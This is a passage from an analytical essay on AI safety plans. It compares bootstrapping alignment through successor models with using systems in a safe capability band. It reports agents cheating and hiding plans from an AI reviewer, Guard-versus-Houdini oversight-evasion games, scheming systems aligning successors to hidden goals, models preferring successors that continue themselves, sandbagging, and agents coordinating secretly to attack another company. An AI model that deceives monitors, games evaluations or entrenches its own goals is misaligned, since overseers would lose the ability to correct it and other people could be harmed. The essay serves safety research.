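Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The participants had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas in total. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass that idea.

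The agents could repeatedly test and improve their ideas, while the people could not see how theirs performed and revise them. The agents' result for each failure was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and since some methods score well by luck, the top score probably overstates how good that method is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and kept the model's general ability intact, so the agents only had to score above zero to do better. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

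A second test gives better evidence on whether agents need human direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. This result applies only to the search for a method, because people had already decided which failures to fix and how to measure them.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and the researchers excluded 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Ten agents built training data to imitate a benchmark, and eight tried to hide a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their proposals. Some did more than one of these. Only one excluded method had ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

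This is encouraging, but the 2.4% figure includes only cheating that the monitors detected. The monitors were AI models, and Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, made the final decision on each suspicious case. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### When Claude Sonnet 5 trained a more capable model

In these experiments a strong model fixed much weaker ones, but the bootstrapping plan needs a model to help align one more capable than itself. Chen and colleagues tested this case by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training, to align. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, and the Opus checkpoint scores 158.

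Sonnet 5 could write and select training data but not change the training method. It had to improve ten kinds of behaviour together, and the researchers rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse. They also rejected models that refused more harmless requests or more often recognised that they were in a test. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best contained only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65% on the Petri alignment audit. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

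This is the most direct evidence so far for the early part of the bootstrapping plan. A model quickly did useful alignment work on a more capable model. By comparison, alignment training for the open model Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Two details make the result less impressive than it looks from the two percentages alone. The checkpoint had already received some training on alignment-related data, so Sonnet 5 was continuing work that Anthropic had begun. The two models were also close in ability, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger gaps.

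Petri gave an independent check on the agents' methods when they were optimising benchmarks. Here, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts at the same measure. Finding out how much of the gain was real would require testing the model in a different way.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last. Companies often follow alignment training with extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and this might bring back the bad behaviour. The researchers also warn that a method could harm abilities they did not measure, and that the ten behaviours do not cover all of alignment. The ten do not include scheming, which the bootstrapping laboratory most needs to rule out in Agent 1.

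A blog version of the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title omits "reliably" and refers to "well-characterized" failures, which describes the evidence better. Agents cannot search for a fix to a failure that nobody knows how to measure, and some dangerous behaviour may be new or very rare in the next model.

The authors also expect progress to slow as the failures get harder to observe. An agent that gets a score every half hour can try up to 48 methods a day. If the failure appears only when a model works on its own for three days, the agent can try ten a month. Capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get, may not slow as much.

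Another experiment shows that this kind of search already works well for improving capabilities. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents trained the same small model that Wen and colleagues used as their student. Over 104 hours, they raised its average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the developer's own finished version. On a separate set of matching tasks, their model scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9. The work cost about $12,000. The agents mainly combined known methods, and they were limited most by a lack of varied ideas.

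### Research questions with no score to improve

Agents have done much worse when they had to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The first question was how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them, a subject close to alignment. The second was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data.

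The researchers gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and separate computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without help, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a handful of signals that might reveal unusual data, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of that kind could, which the human reviewer called "a huge leap".

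The agents also had AI reviewers, including one that read each draft as a conference referee would. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

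Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to game the result. The agents dropped attractive claims that their experiments did not support. Smaller agents working under them made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. Agents cheated more in the experiments with a score, perhaps because they could try to raise it after every attempt. The agents in this study were honest but still did poor research, so preventing cheating would not be enough to produce a good automated researcher.

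The study is small, with two papers and five runs. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. When the researchers repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures, although this agent found a more realistic dataset. Anthropic restricts the use of its stronger Fable 5 model for this kind of research, so the researchers could not test it.

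Studies in other fields have had similar results. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three leading agents in 13 areas of computer science. All fell well short of the standard for top conferences and journals, and some results were fabricated. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists proposed follow-ups to published papers and wrote down what a good one would have to achieve. The agents easily produced work that looked like a follow-up paper, but none met the scientists' standard. A laboratory that has to judge a great deal of AI research quickly could mistake such work for good research.

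### Whether models can judge safety research

The bootstrapping plan eventually needs agents to judge research as well as carry it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety experiments, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing.

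With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points, so the test cannot reliably show which model is best. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs where the researchers, after discussion, were confident and saw a large difference in quality. The models struggled with choices that experts found fairly clear. But nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have been right.

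There is some evidence that newer models have better judgement. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tested how well models rate philosophical arguments, which people cannot check by experiment. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. GPT-5, for example, did better than GPT-4.1. But a newer model's judgement may still not be good enough for a laboratory to rely on.

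*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that research agents could not locate cheating in AI research well enough. This is another reason to treat the 2.4% figure for detected cheating in Chen and colleagues' study as a minimum. The same paper found that people are still pivotal in creating new benchmarks, especially in coming up with the ideas. Agents have succeeded at alignment research mainly when they were given good benchmarks, so this need for people limits how much of the work a laboratory can hand over to agents.

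Assessing a successor is harder still, because more capable models are better at recognising tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that think a lot about what a test is for. Contrary to what people might expect, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

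The tests can help a laboratory judge which of two models is likely to behave better, but the overall safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues describe requires a probability. Even if Agent 1 does better than Agent 0 on every test, the laboratory does not know whether the chance that Agent 1 is scheming is 1% or 20%.

### What remains untested for bootstrapping

Agents have succeeded on tasks where people chose a fixed measure in advance and a computer could apply it. This is the kind of alignment research that people can check most easily. The capability-band plan can use this work now, provided that people keep some tests hidden, use several benchmarks at once and look for cheating. The experiments do not show that the systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe, so they support only the plan's claim that systems in the band can do useful work.

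The bootstrapping plan can use the same work, but it relies on things the experiments did not test. The agents mostly worked towards measures people had chosen, and did not have to decide which failures would matter most in a more capable model. None of them produced an overall safety assessment that researchers could compare with the truth. Researchers could test such assessments by secretly training some models to have a hidden goal and checking whether the agents estimated a higher risk for those models.

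The experiments also did not establish that the research agents were not scheming, and a low rate of cheating for points is weak evidence against scheming. Chen and colleagues' monitors could read the agents' written reasoning, but a scheming agent might not write down its plan.

The test with Sonnet 5 covered one step, between two models of similar ability. The Opus checkpoint that Sonnet 5 improved did not go on to align another model, so the experiment could not show whether that checkpoint would be a better or more trustworthy alignment researcher than Sonnet 5. People also chose the audit and the rules for rejecting bad attempts. In the later stages of the plan, the agents would have to help make those choices, and a mistake in them would affect how everyone judged the next system.

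## How mistakes build up: along a chain of successors and across many uses

The bootstrapping plan works only if every step in a sequence succeeds, while a laboratory in the capability band runs separate projects and may need only some of them to succeed. Small risks therefore combine differently under the two plans. The figures in the examples are invented to illustrate this, because nobody knows the real probabilities.

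### Ten steps that all have to work

Suppose that each time a laboratory moves from one system to its successor, there is a 5% chance of an alignment failure that nobody notices. If the risk never changes and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through ten generations without such a failure is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

A laboratory that gets each generation right 95% of the time would still have about a 40% chance of at least one unnoticed failure over ten generations. If new checks caught four out of five of the failures that people used to miss, the risk per generation would fall from 5% to 1%, and the chance of ten generations without an unnoticed failure would rise from about 60% to about 90%. Over a single generation, the same checks would raise the chance of success only from 95% to 99%.

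The risk at each step probably changes along the chain. If alignment gets harder faster than the checks improve, the risk might start at 5% and double with each generation, which would leave a 41% chance of four clean generations. If the laboratory learns from each step and the risk halves each time instead, a chain of any length would have at least a 90% chance of staying clean. Two people who agree that the first step is 95% safe can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the plan.

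The steps are not independent either. Suppose the 5% is the chance that the laboratory's whole approach to alignment is unsound, and that a sound approach works every time. The chance that all ten generations are aligned is then 95%, because they all depend on the same approach. But in the other 5% of cases every generation fails, and the chain never contains an aligned system that could point out the problem.

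One failure can also cause others. If Agent 3 is misaligned and nobody notices, it will still help align and assess Agent 4, so the risk of failure at that step may be far higher than 5%.

Supporters of bootstrapping can reply that a chain may also recover, as Clymer hoped when he compared alignment to a ball that rolls back to the middle of a bowl. Suppose a sound system has a 5% chance of producing a faulty successor, but a faulty system has a 50% chance of producing a sound one. The chance that any later system is faulty then settles at:

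0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 0.09

The tenth system would have about a 9% chance of being faulty, compared with 40% if faults always persist.

The chance of repair depends on the fault. An honest but careless system may use a poor statistical test, and its more capable successor may spot the mistake when it rereads the work. A scheming system would try to stop its successor from correcting the fault, so the chance of repair could be close to zero in the case that matters most. Repair can also come too late. There is still a 40% chance that at least one of the ten systems is faulty, and even one could do something irreversible before its successor arrives.

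### When each system oversees the next

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones. They then worked out what this implies for what they call nested scalable oversight, a chain in which a trusted system oversees a stronger one, which people then trust to oversee one that is stronger still.

The experiments used four games in which a model called the Guard tries to catch a model called the Houdini, which has instructions to get past it. In one game, the Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard audits the code. In another, the Guard judges a debate between two models that argue for opposite answers. The other two are the party game Mafia and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company.

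Each model received a rating in each role, using the Elo system that chess players use. The ratings give the Guard's chance of winning:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

If the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard has a 50% chance of winning. If the Houdini is rated 400 points higher, the Guard wins about one game in 11. The chain holds only if the Guard wins at every step, so the probabilities multiply.

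Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard but require more of them. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage when the two models have equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The laboratory wants to oversee a system 800 points above the first one it trusts.

| Number of steps | Points gained per step | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
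|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 80 | 86% | 23% |

In the example, four steps are much better than one, but ten are worse than four. The bootstrapping plan relies on small steps, but a laboratory can make them too small if some risk remains at each one. Engels and colleagues found that dividing the gap into smaller steps does not help when the game favours the Houdini at equal ability.

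They also estimated the chance of success in their own four games when the target system is 400 points above the first Guard on a public ranking of chatbots. With the best number of steps, the chance was 9.4% for the role-play, 10.0% for the hidden flaw, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for debate. A judge who guesses in debate is right half the time, which makes that figure less encouraging.

These are not estimates of whether bootstrapping would work, because the Houdini was always trying to escape detection, while Agent 1 may not be scheming at all. For example, if Agent 1 has a 10% chance of scheming and the laboratory catches half of all schemers, the chance of an unnoticed failure is 5%. The models were also role-playing, and the researchers tested only single steps and calculated the rest. They say that real steps may depend on one another in ways that "compound or attenuate errors".

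The differences between the games may be more useful to a laboratory than the percentages. In debate and the role-play, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis gained little. In the code game, extra ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, because stronger models more often wrote flaws that worked, not because they hid them better. A laboratory would want to rely on checks in which the overseer gains more from extra ability than the system being checked does.

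Engels and colleagues also give a formula for repeated risks. If a laboratory goes through the process once every interval τ, and each round has a probability p of permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control after time t is:

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If each round carries a 5% risk of misalignment, the chance that the chain is still aligned falls to one half after about 13 or 14 rounds. That takes nearly seven years if a round lasts six months, but little more than a year if it lasts one month. If AI research shortens the time between generations without making each one safer, the same risk builds up sooner.

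### How a fault could pass to a successor

A system can influence its successor through the training data it produces as well as through its reports, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when it improved an early version of Opus 4.8. Researchers have found that a model can sometimes pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output seems unrelated to the trait, an effect they call subliminal learning.

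In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a trait survives many generations. They trained three copies of a small open model to prefer owls, had each copy write 30,000 lists of numbers, and filtered out any list that contained words. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, and that copy wrote the lists for the next one. When asked to choose an animal, the owl-loving models mentioned owls every time, the next generation 55.6% of the time, and the tenth 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

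The trait faded but did not disappear. After the first step, each generation kept about 90% of what remained. This somewhat supports the idea that faults shrink along a chain, but every generation started from the same original model, which showed no preference for owls. Vo and colleagues did not test what happens when each system continues from the previous one, and they say the trait might then grow stronger. They also chose two of the three chains because a large share of the data survived the filter, so the rates may not be typical.

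The trait could also persist without appearing in the models' answers. When the researchers removed the standard instruction that the models had seen during training, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but a measurement of the models' internal activity still detected the trait on every question. A laboratory that tested only behaviour, and only without that instruction, would have concluded that the trait was gone. The internal measurement would be hard to use in practice, because Vo and colleagues built it by comparing the original model with models they knew favoured owls, and a laboratory looking for an unknown fault would have no such examples.

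There is good reason to doubt that this effect matters much for leading models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to LoRA, a low-compute training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and usually when the test instructions differed from the training instructions. Vo and colleagues also used LoRA.

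*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment can also pass from teacher to student, even when the teacher only scores text that the student wrote. This setup is close to having Agent 0 grade Agent 1's answers during training.

A chain can also drift gradually. Suppose a laboratory accepts any successor whose behaviour differs from its predecessor's by less than three points on some scale, and each new system differs by two points in the same direction. Every system passes, but the tenth successor is 20 points from the original system. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for safeguarding systems that improve themselves, avoids this by measuring drift from the original model. That comparison may become less informative as the systems grow more capable, because later systems can do things the original could not.

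Systems may also change the rules for accepting their successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a revised system could loosen the criteria for accepting changes, so people have to recheck the safety guarantees after each revision. Researchers have proved some results about how idealised agents can keep their goals while modifying themselves, but it is still unknown whether language models can do so over a long series of changes.

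### A system that aligns its successor to itself

A scheming system could also pass faults along the chain deliberately. Suppose Agent 3 has a hidden goal, and the laboratory asks it to train Agent 4 to follow the company's instructions. Agent 3 could instead train Agent 4 to pursue the hidden goal and design tests that Agent 4 would pass. If Agent 4 then did the same with Agent 5, each new system would be successfully aligned with its predecessor, but both would have the wrong goal. Better alignment methods would make this worse, because they would help each system pass on the hidden goal more reliably.

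There is some early evidence about what models say they would do. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on short dialogues about what the word "I" means for an AI. Different versions learned that "I" refers to the model's goal, its preferences, its family of models, its exact parameters, or the process running at that moment. The dialogues did not tell the models what to want or do.

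The researchers then asked each model to imagine that it had built a more capable successor and would soon retire. The model could make the successor a continuation of itself, have it put the old model's instructions above the operator's, or have it follow the operator. The original models chose the operator 96% of the time. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor their own continuation 48%, 44% and 43% of the time. The versions that identified with their parameters or running process, which a successor could not share, still chose the operator about 85% of the time.

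Versions that identified with their preferences approved their own shutdown 84% of the time when an identical copy would take over their work, but only 13% of the time when an unrelated model would. A system may be willing to retire as long as its successor shares its preferences, so a laboratory that treats willingness to be replaced as a good sign would learn more by asking the system to accept a successor with different preferences.

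Hao and Ho's models only chose between options in imaginary situations, and none trained a successor. Hao and Ho trained each version once, on a small set of dialogues. The results show that a model's stated choices about its successor can change without anyone training it to make those choices, but they don't show that a real research agent would act on them.

### Many uses, where one success may be enough

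Breadth changes the arithmetic. Suppose a laboratory in the capability band pursues five lines of safety work, each with a 40% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 0.92

If all five rely on the same model and its weaknesses make them succeed or fail together, the chance is only 40%. If three of them share a model and succeed or fail together while the other two are independent, the laboratory in effect has three independent chances, and the figure is about 78%. Using many systems and methods helps only to the extent that they differ.

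One success is enough only if the projects can replace one another. Better forecasts, for example, do not make up for the lack of a way to align the next system. If safety depends on two particular projects, each with an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 16%, whatever happens to the other three.

Each use also adds exposure. If each of the five has an independent 2% chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is:

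1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.10

If all five uses rely on one model and fail together, the chance of any accident falls to 2%, but all five accidents happen at once. A laboratory might be able to contain a leak from its chip project while its other systems are working normally, but that would be much harder if the model guarding its network were failing too. This matters for the upper edge of the band, because staff may judge each use safe on the assumption that the others are still working.

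Each additional project brings less benefit than the one before. With the same figures, a sixth independent project raises the chance of at least one success by about three percentage points, and an eighth raises it by about one. Each of these also raises the chance of an accident by nearly two points. The number of projects worth running depends on how bad an accident could be, so the band's requirement that no use can cause a catastrophe matters more as the number of uses grows.

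The band laboratory also faces repeated risks, because it must judge whether each new model is inside the band. Ten judgements, each with a 5% chance of error, give the same 60% chance of no errors as ten generations of bootstrapping. Unlike in bootstrapping, a wrong judgement about one model need not affect the next, as long as people and older systems do the measuring. If the laboratory lets each model help to evaluate its replacement, errors can accumulate as they do in a bootstrapping chain.

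### How alike the mistakes of different models are

Using models from different companies does less to keep failures apart than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had guessed at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

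Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. The grader overrated weaker models by accepting wrong answers it had also chosen, and underrated stronger models by rejecting right answers it had missed. In the bootstrapping plan, the grader is usually weaker than the model it grades and comes from the same company, so it may accept errors they share and reject some of the successor's best work.

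Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much extra information several AI judges provide. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, together they are worth roughly this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the main group of ten judges, the correlation was 0.21, so the group was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

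The strongest judges were more accurate, but their errors were more alike. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they provided as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a group of six leading ones doubled that measure, from about 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the three strongest was right 93.3% of the time, slightly more often than a vote of the larger mixed group, at 91.5%. A laboratory that wants varied mistakes may have to accept some less capable judges, and majority voting will not always make good use of them.

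Forecasting shows a similar pattern. On 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By Hossain and colleagues' formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. A government that consulted all three would have learned little more than if it had consulted one, though newer models may differ.

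Mixing models still brings some benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, describes an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a combination of different models shared fewer failures. Reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The paper also warns against assuming that models from different companies are independent, since companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same underlying models.

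Comparing models two at a time can miss how often they all fail together. For example, three reviewers might each be wrong half the time, with the first two independent and the third wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong. Each pair is wrong together only as often as two independent reviewers would be, yet all three are wrong together a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) looked for this kind of shared failure by giving hard mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But no vote among the models could have solved those problems, because none of them had the right answer.

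### Ten reports that share one assumption

Correlated errors matter most when a laboratory combines many results into an overall safety assessment. Suppose staff think there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that Agent 1 is scheming. Agents then write ten research reports on Agent 1. Each report has an 80% chance of concluding "safe" if Agent 1 is safe and a 40% chance if it is scheming. All ten conclude "safe".

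If the reports are independent, each one halves the odds that Agent 1 is scheming:

1/4 × (0.4/0.8)^10 = 1/4096

This is a probability of about 0.02%, which looks excellent. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten reports rest on the same false assumption, in which case each concludes "safe" with a probability of 0.8 whether or not Agent 1 is scheming. The odds become:

1/4 × (0.9 × (0.4/0.8)^10 + 0.1) ≈ 0.025

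The probability that Agent 1 is scheming is now about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than before. Nobody has found a mistake in any of the ten reports, and the uncertainty stated in each may be correct. The staff went wrong by counting them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues give an example of this kind, in which ten papers all assume the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. They write that uncertainty is shared because copies of one model share parameters and training, human reviewers share biases, and research papers share methods and ideas.

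More reports of the same kind would barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the case in which the assumption is false. Even a thousand would leave the probability at about 2.4%. One more report that avoids the assumption, and is otherwise just as reliable, would lower it to about 1.2%, as would a study of the assumption itself that cut the doubt about it from 10% to 5%. A laboratory with thousands of AI researchers may be tempted to ask for more of the experiments that are easy to repeat, when it needs a few that could fail for different reasons.

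The calculation is easy because the example gives the chance that the assumption is false, but in practice staff may not know that the reports share an assumption. The links between reports can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues consider an Agent 1 that learns to manipulate its own training, which would make every paper that had treated this as impossible unreliable at once.

Several methods might reduce the problem. A laboratory could map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, using diagrams like those engineers already use in safety cases. Researchers could test whether AI agents combine linked predictions correctly, using sets of related events whose outcomes are known. A laboratory could also ask an agent to choose the few most important papers, which would make the links easier to follow, but the conclusion would then depend on the agent's choice. An agent could also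 produce a small number of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. Researchers would score these studies by how well a different agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. People would have less to check, though an assumption behind the whole body of research could remain in the new studies.

The tests used to judge whether a model is inside the capability band can also share an assumption. If ten tests of dangerous abilities all depend on the model trying its best, and it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), all ten can wrongly suggest that it lacks those abilities.

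## Is there still a level of capability that is both useful and safe enough?

The capability band has to last long enough for people to use it, and a laboratory that relies on one aligned system to align its successors has to establish that the first system is trustworthy before anyone builds a system that people cannot restrain. Leike and Carlsmith described these plans when models could do much less research and much less damage than they could by the autumn of 2026.

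### How much research the systems now do

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. The 26% of research and development that Claude led in August is the share at AL4, the next level up. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4 and none was at AL5. Anthropic estimated these shares from Slack messages and other internal records, so their accuracy depends on how well the records show who did what.

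OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked, though this figure measures effort, not results. People still set the research priorities, decided which results to follow up and stepped in during most of the longer tasks that succeeded.

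Both companies' figures cover AI research as a whole, while the band requires useful safety work. Anthropic also reported that, in one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the power used where AI was driving the research. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work, so the true shares may be higher. Even so, most of the AI labour that could have gone to safety went elsewhere. A company can have systems inside the band and get little safety from them because it gives them other work.

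The systems have some of the skills that safety research needs. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the findings of existing papers from their original code and data. Anthropic reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. A laboratory could use this skill to check the experiments that other agents run.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside check on such claims. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Its main estimate, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and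 October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Most of this help still came from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

The public version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports him saying that explaining the speed-up in detail would show other developers how to go faster. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, although METR had more access than any outsider had previously described and does not accept payment from the companies it assesses.

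Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This could be consistent with a doubling overall if AI speeds up only part of the work. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole goes faster by:

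1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.55 and s = 12, the overall speedup is about 2. Even if AI did its 55% instantly, the work as a whole would go only 2.2 times as fast, because people would still do the other 45% at the old speed. To go much faster, the company would have to give AI more of that 45%, which includes choosing research questions and judging results.

The staff estimates may also be too high. METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions. Earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The estimate of a doubling is more reliable because it rests mainly on test scores, but those scores measure well-specified tasks, the kind on which AI improves fastest.

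### What the incidents of 2026 reveal about danger

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives some evidence about what the systems involved could do and what they were trying to do, but most of the evidence concerns failed safeguards. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A separate METR investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

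A bootstrapping laboratory would find that motive less alarming than a hidden goal, since it resembles the search for scoring tricks by Wen and colleagues' agents. It offers little comfort to a band laboratory, because the agents harmed another company without seeking power. The band's upper edge depends on how well the limits on the agents work in practice. OpenAI's isolation failed, and the company took more than a week to connect the attack with its own agents, so the edge for this kind of test was lower than a laboratory would have concluded from its safeguards on paper. The incident does not show that the agents were beyond the edge, because it fell far short of a catastrophe, but it does suggest that staff should test what hundreds of copies can do together as well as what one copy can do alone.

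On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary signs that its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the most severe level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous models. It then required staff to run Astra only in higher-security research environments. Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed the rating and would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

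The rating matters for the upper edge of the band because a model that good at cyberattacks may be able to defeat the limits that contained earlier models. The rating does not show that Astra wants to attack anyone, or that any safeguard failed. OpenAI moved Astra to more secure machines to try to raise the edge again. Whether that worked depends on how well those machines would resist Astra itself, and a weaker model's failure to break in would be poor evidence of that.

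The range of safe capability can also shrink without any increase in a model's ability to attack. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. Staff rely on monitoring to stop an agent after it has started to misbehave. If a model's written reasoning reveals less about what it is doing, monitoring becomes less effective, and the upper edge of the safe range falls for every task that depends on it. A bootstrapping laboratory would also lose evidence about the model's motives.

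Anthropic's monitoring figures show how hard it is to infer motives from behaviour. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful, or that the monitor misses most of their attempts. Staff can distinguish the two explanations by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches. In March 2026, METR published a related test in which its own staff attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems.

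Companies also publish overall risk judgements, such as Anthropic's rating of the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low. These combine evidence about ability, motives and safeguards, so a low rating does not show which of them the company is relying on. A low rating that depends mostly on good motives supports the bootstrapping plan but does little to establish the band's upper edge, while one that depends on strong limits does the reverse.

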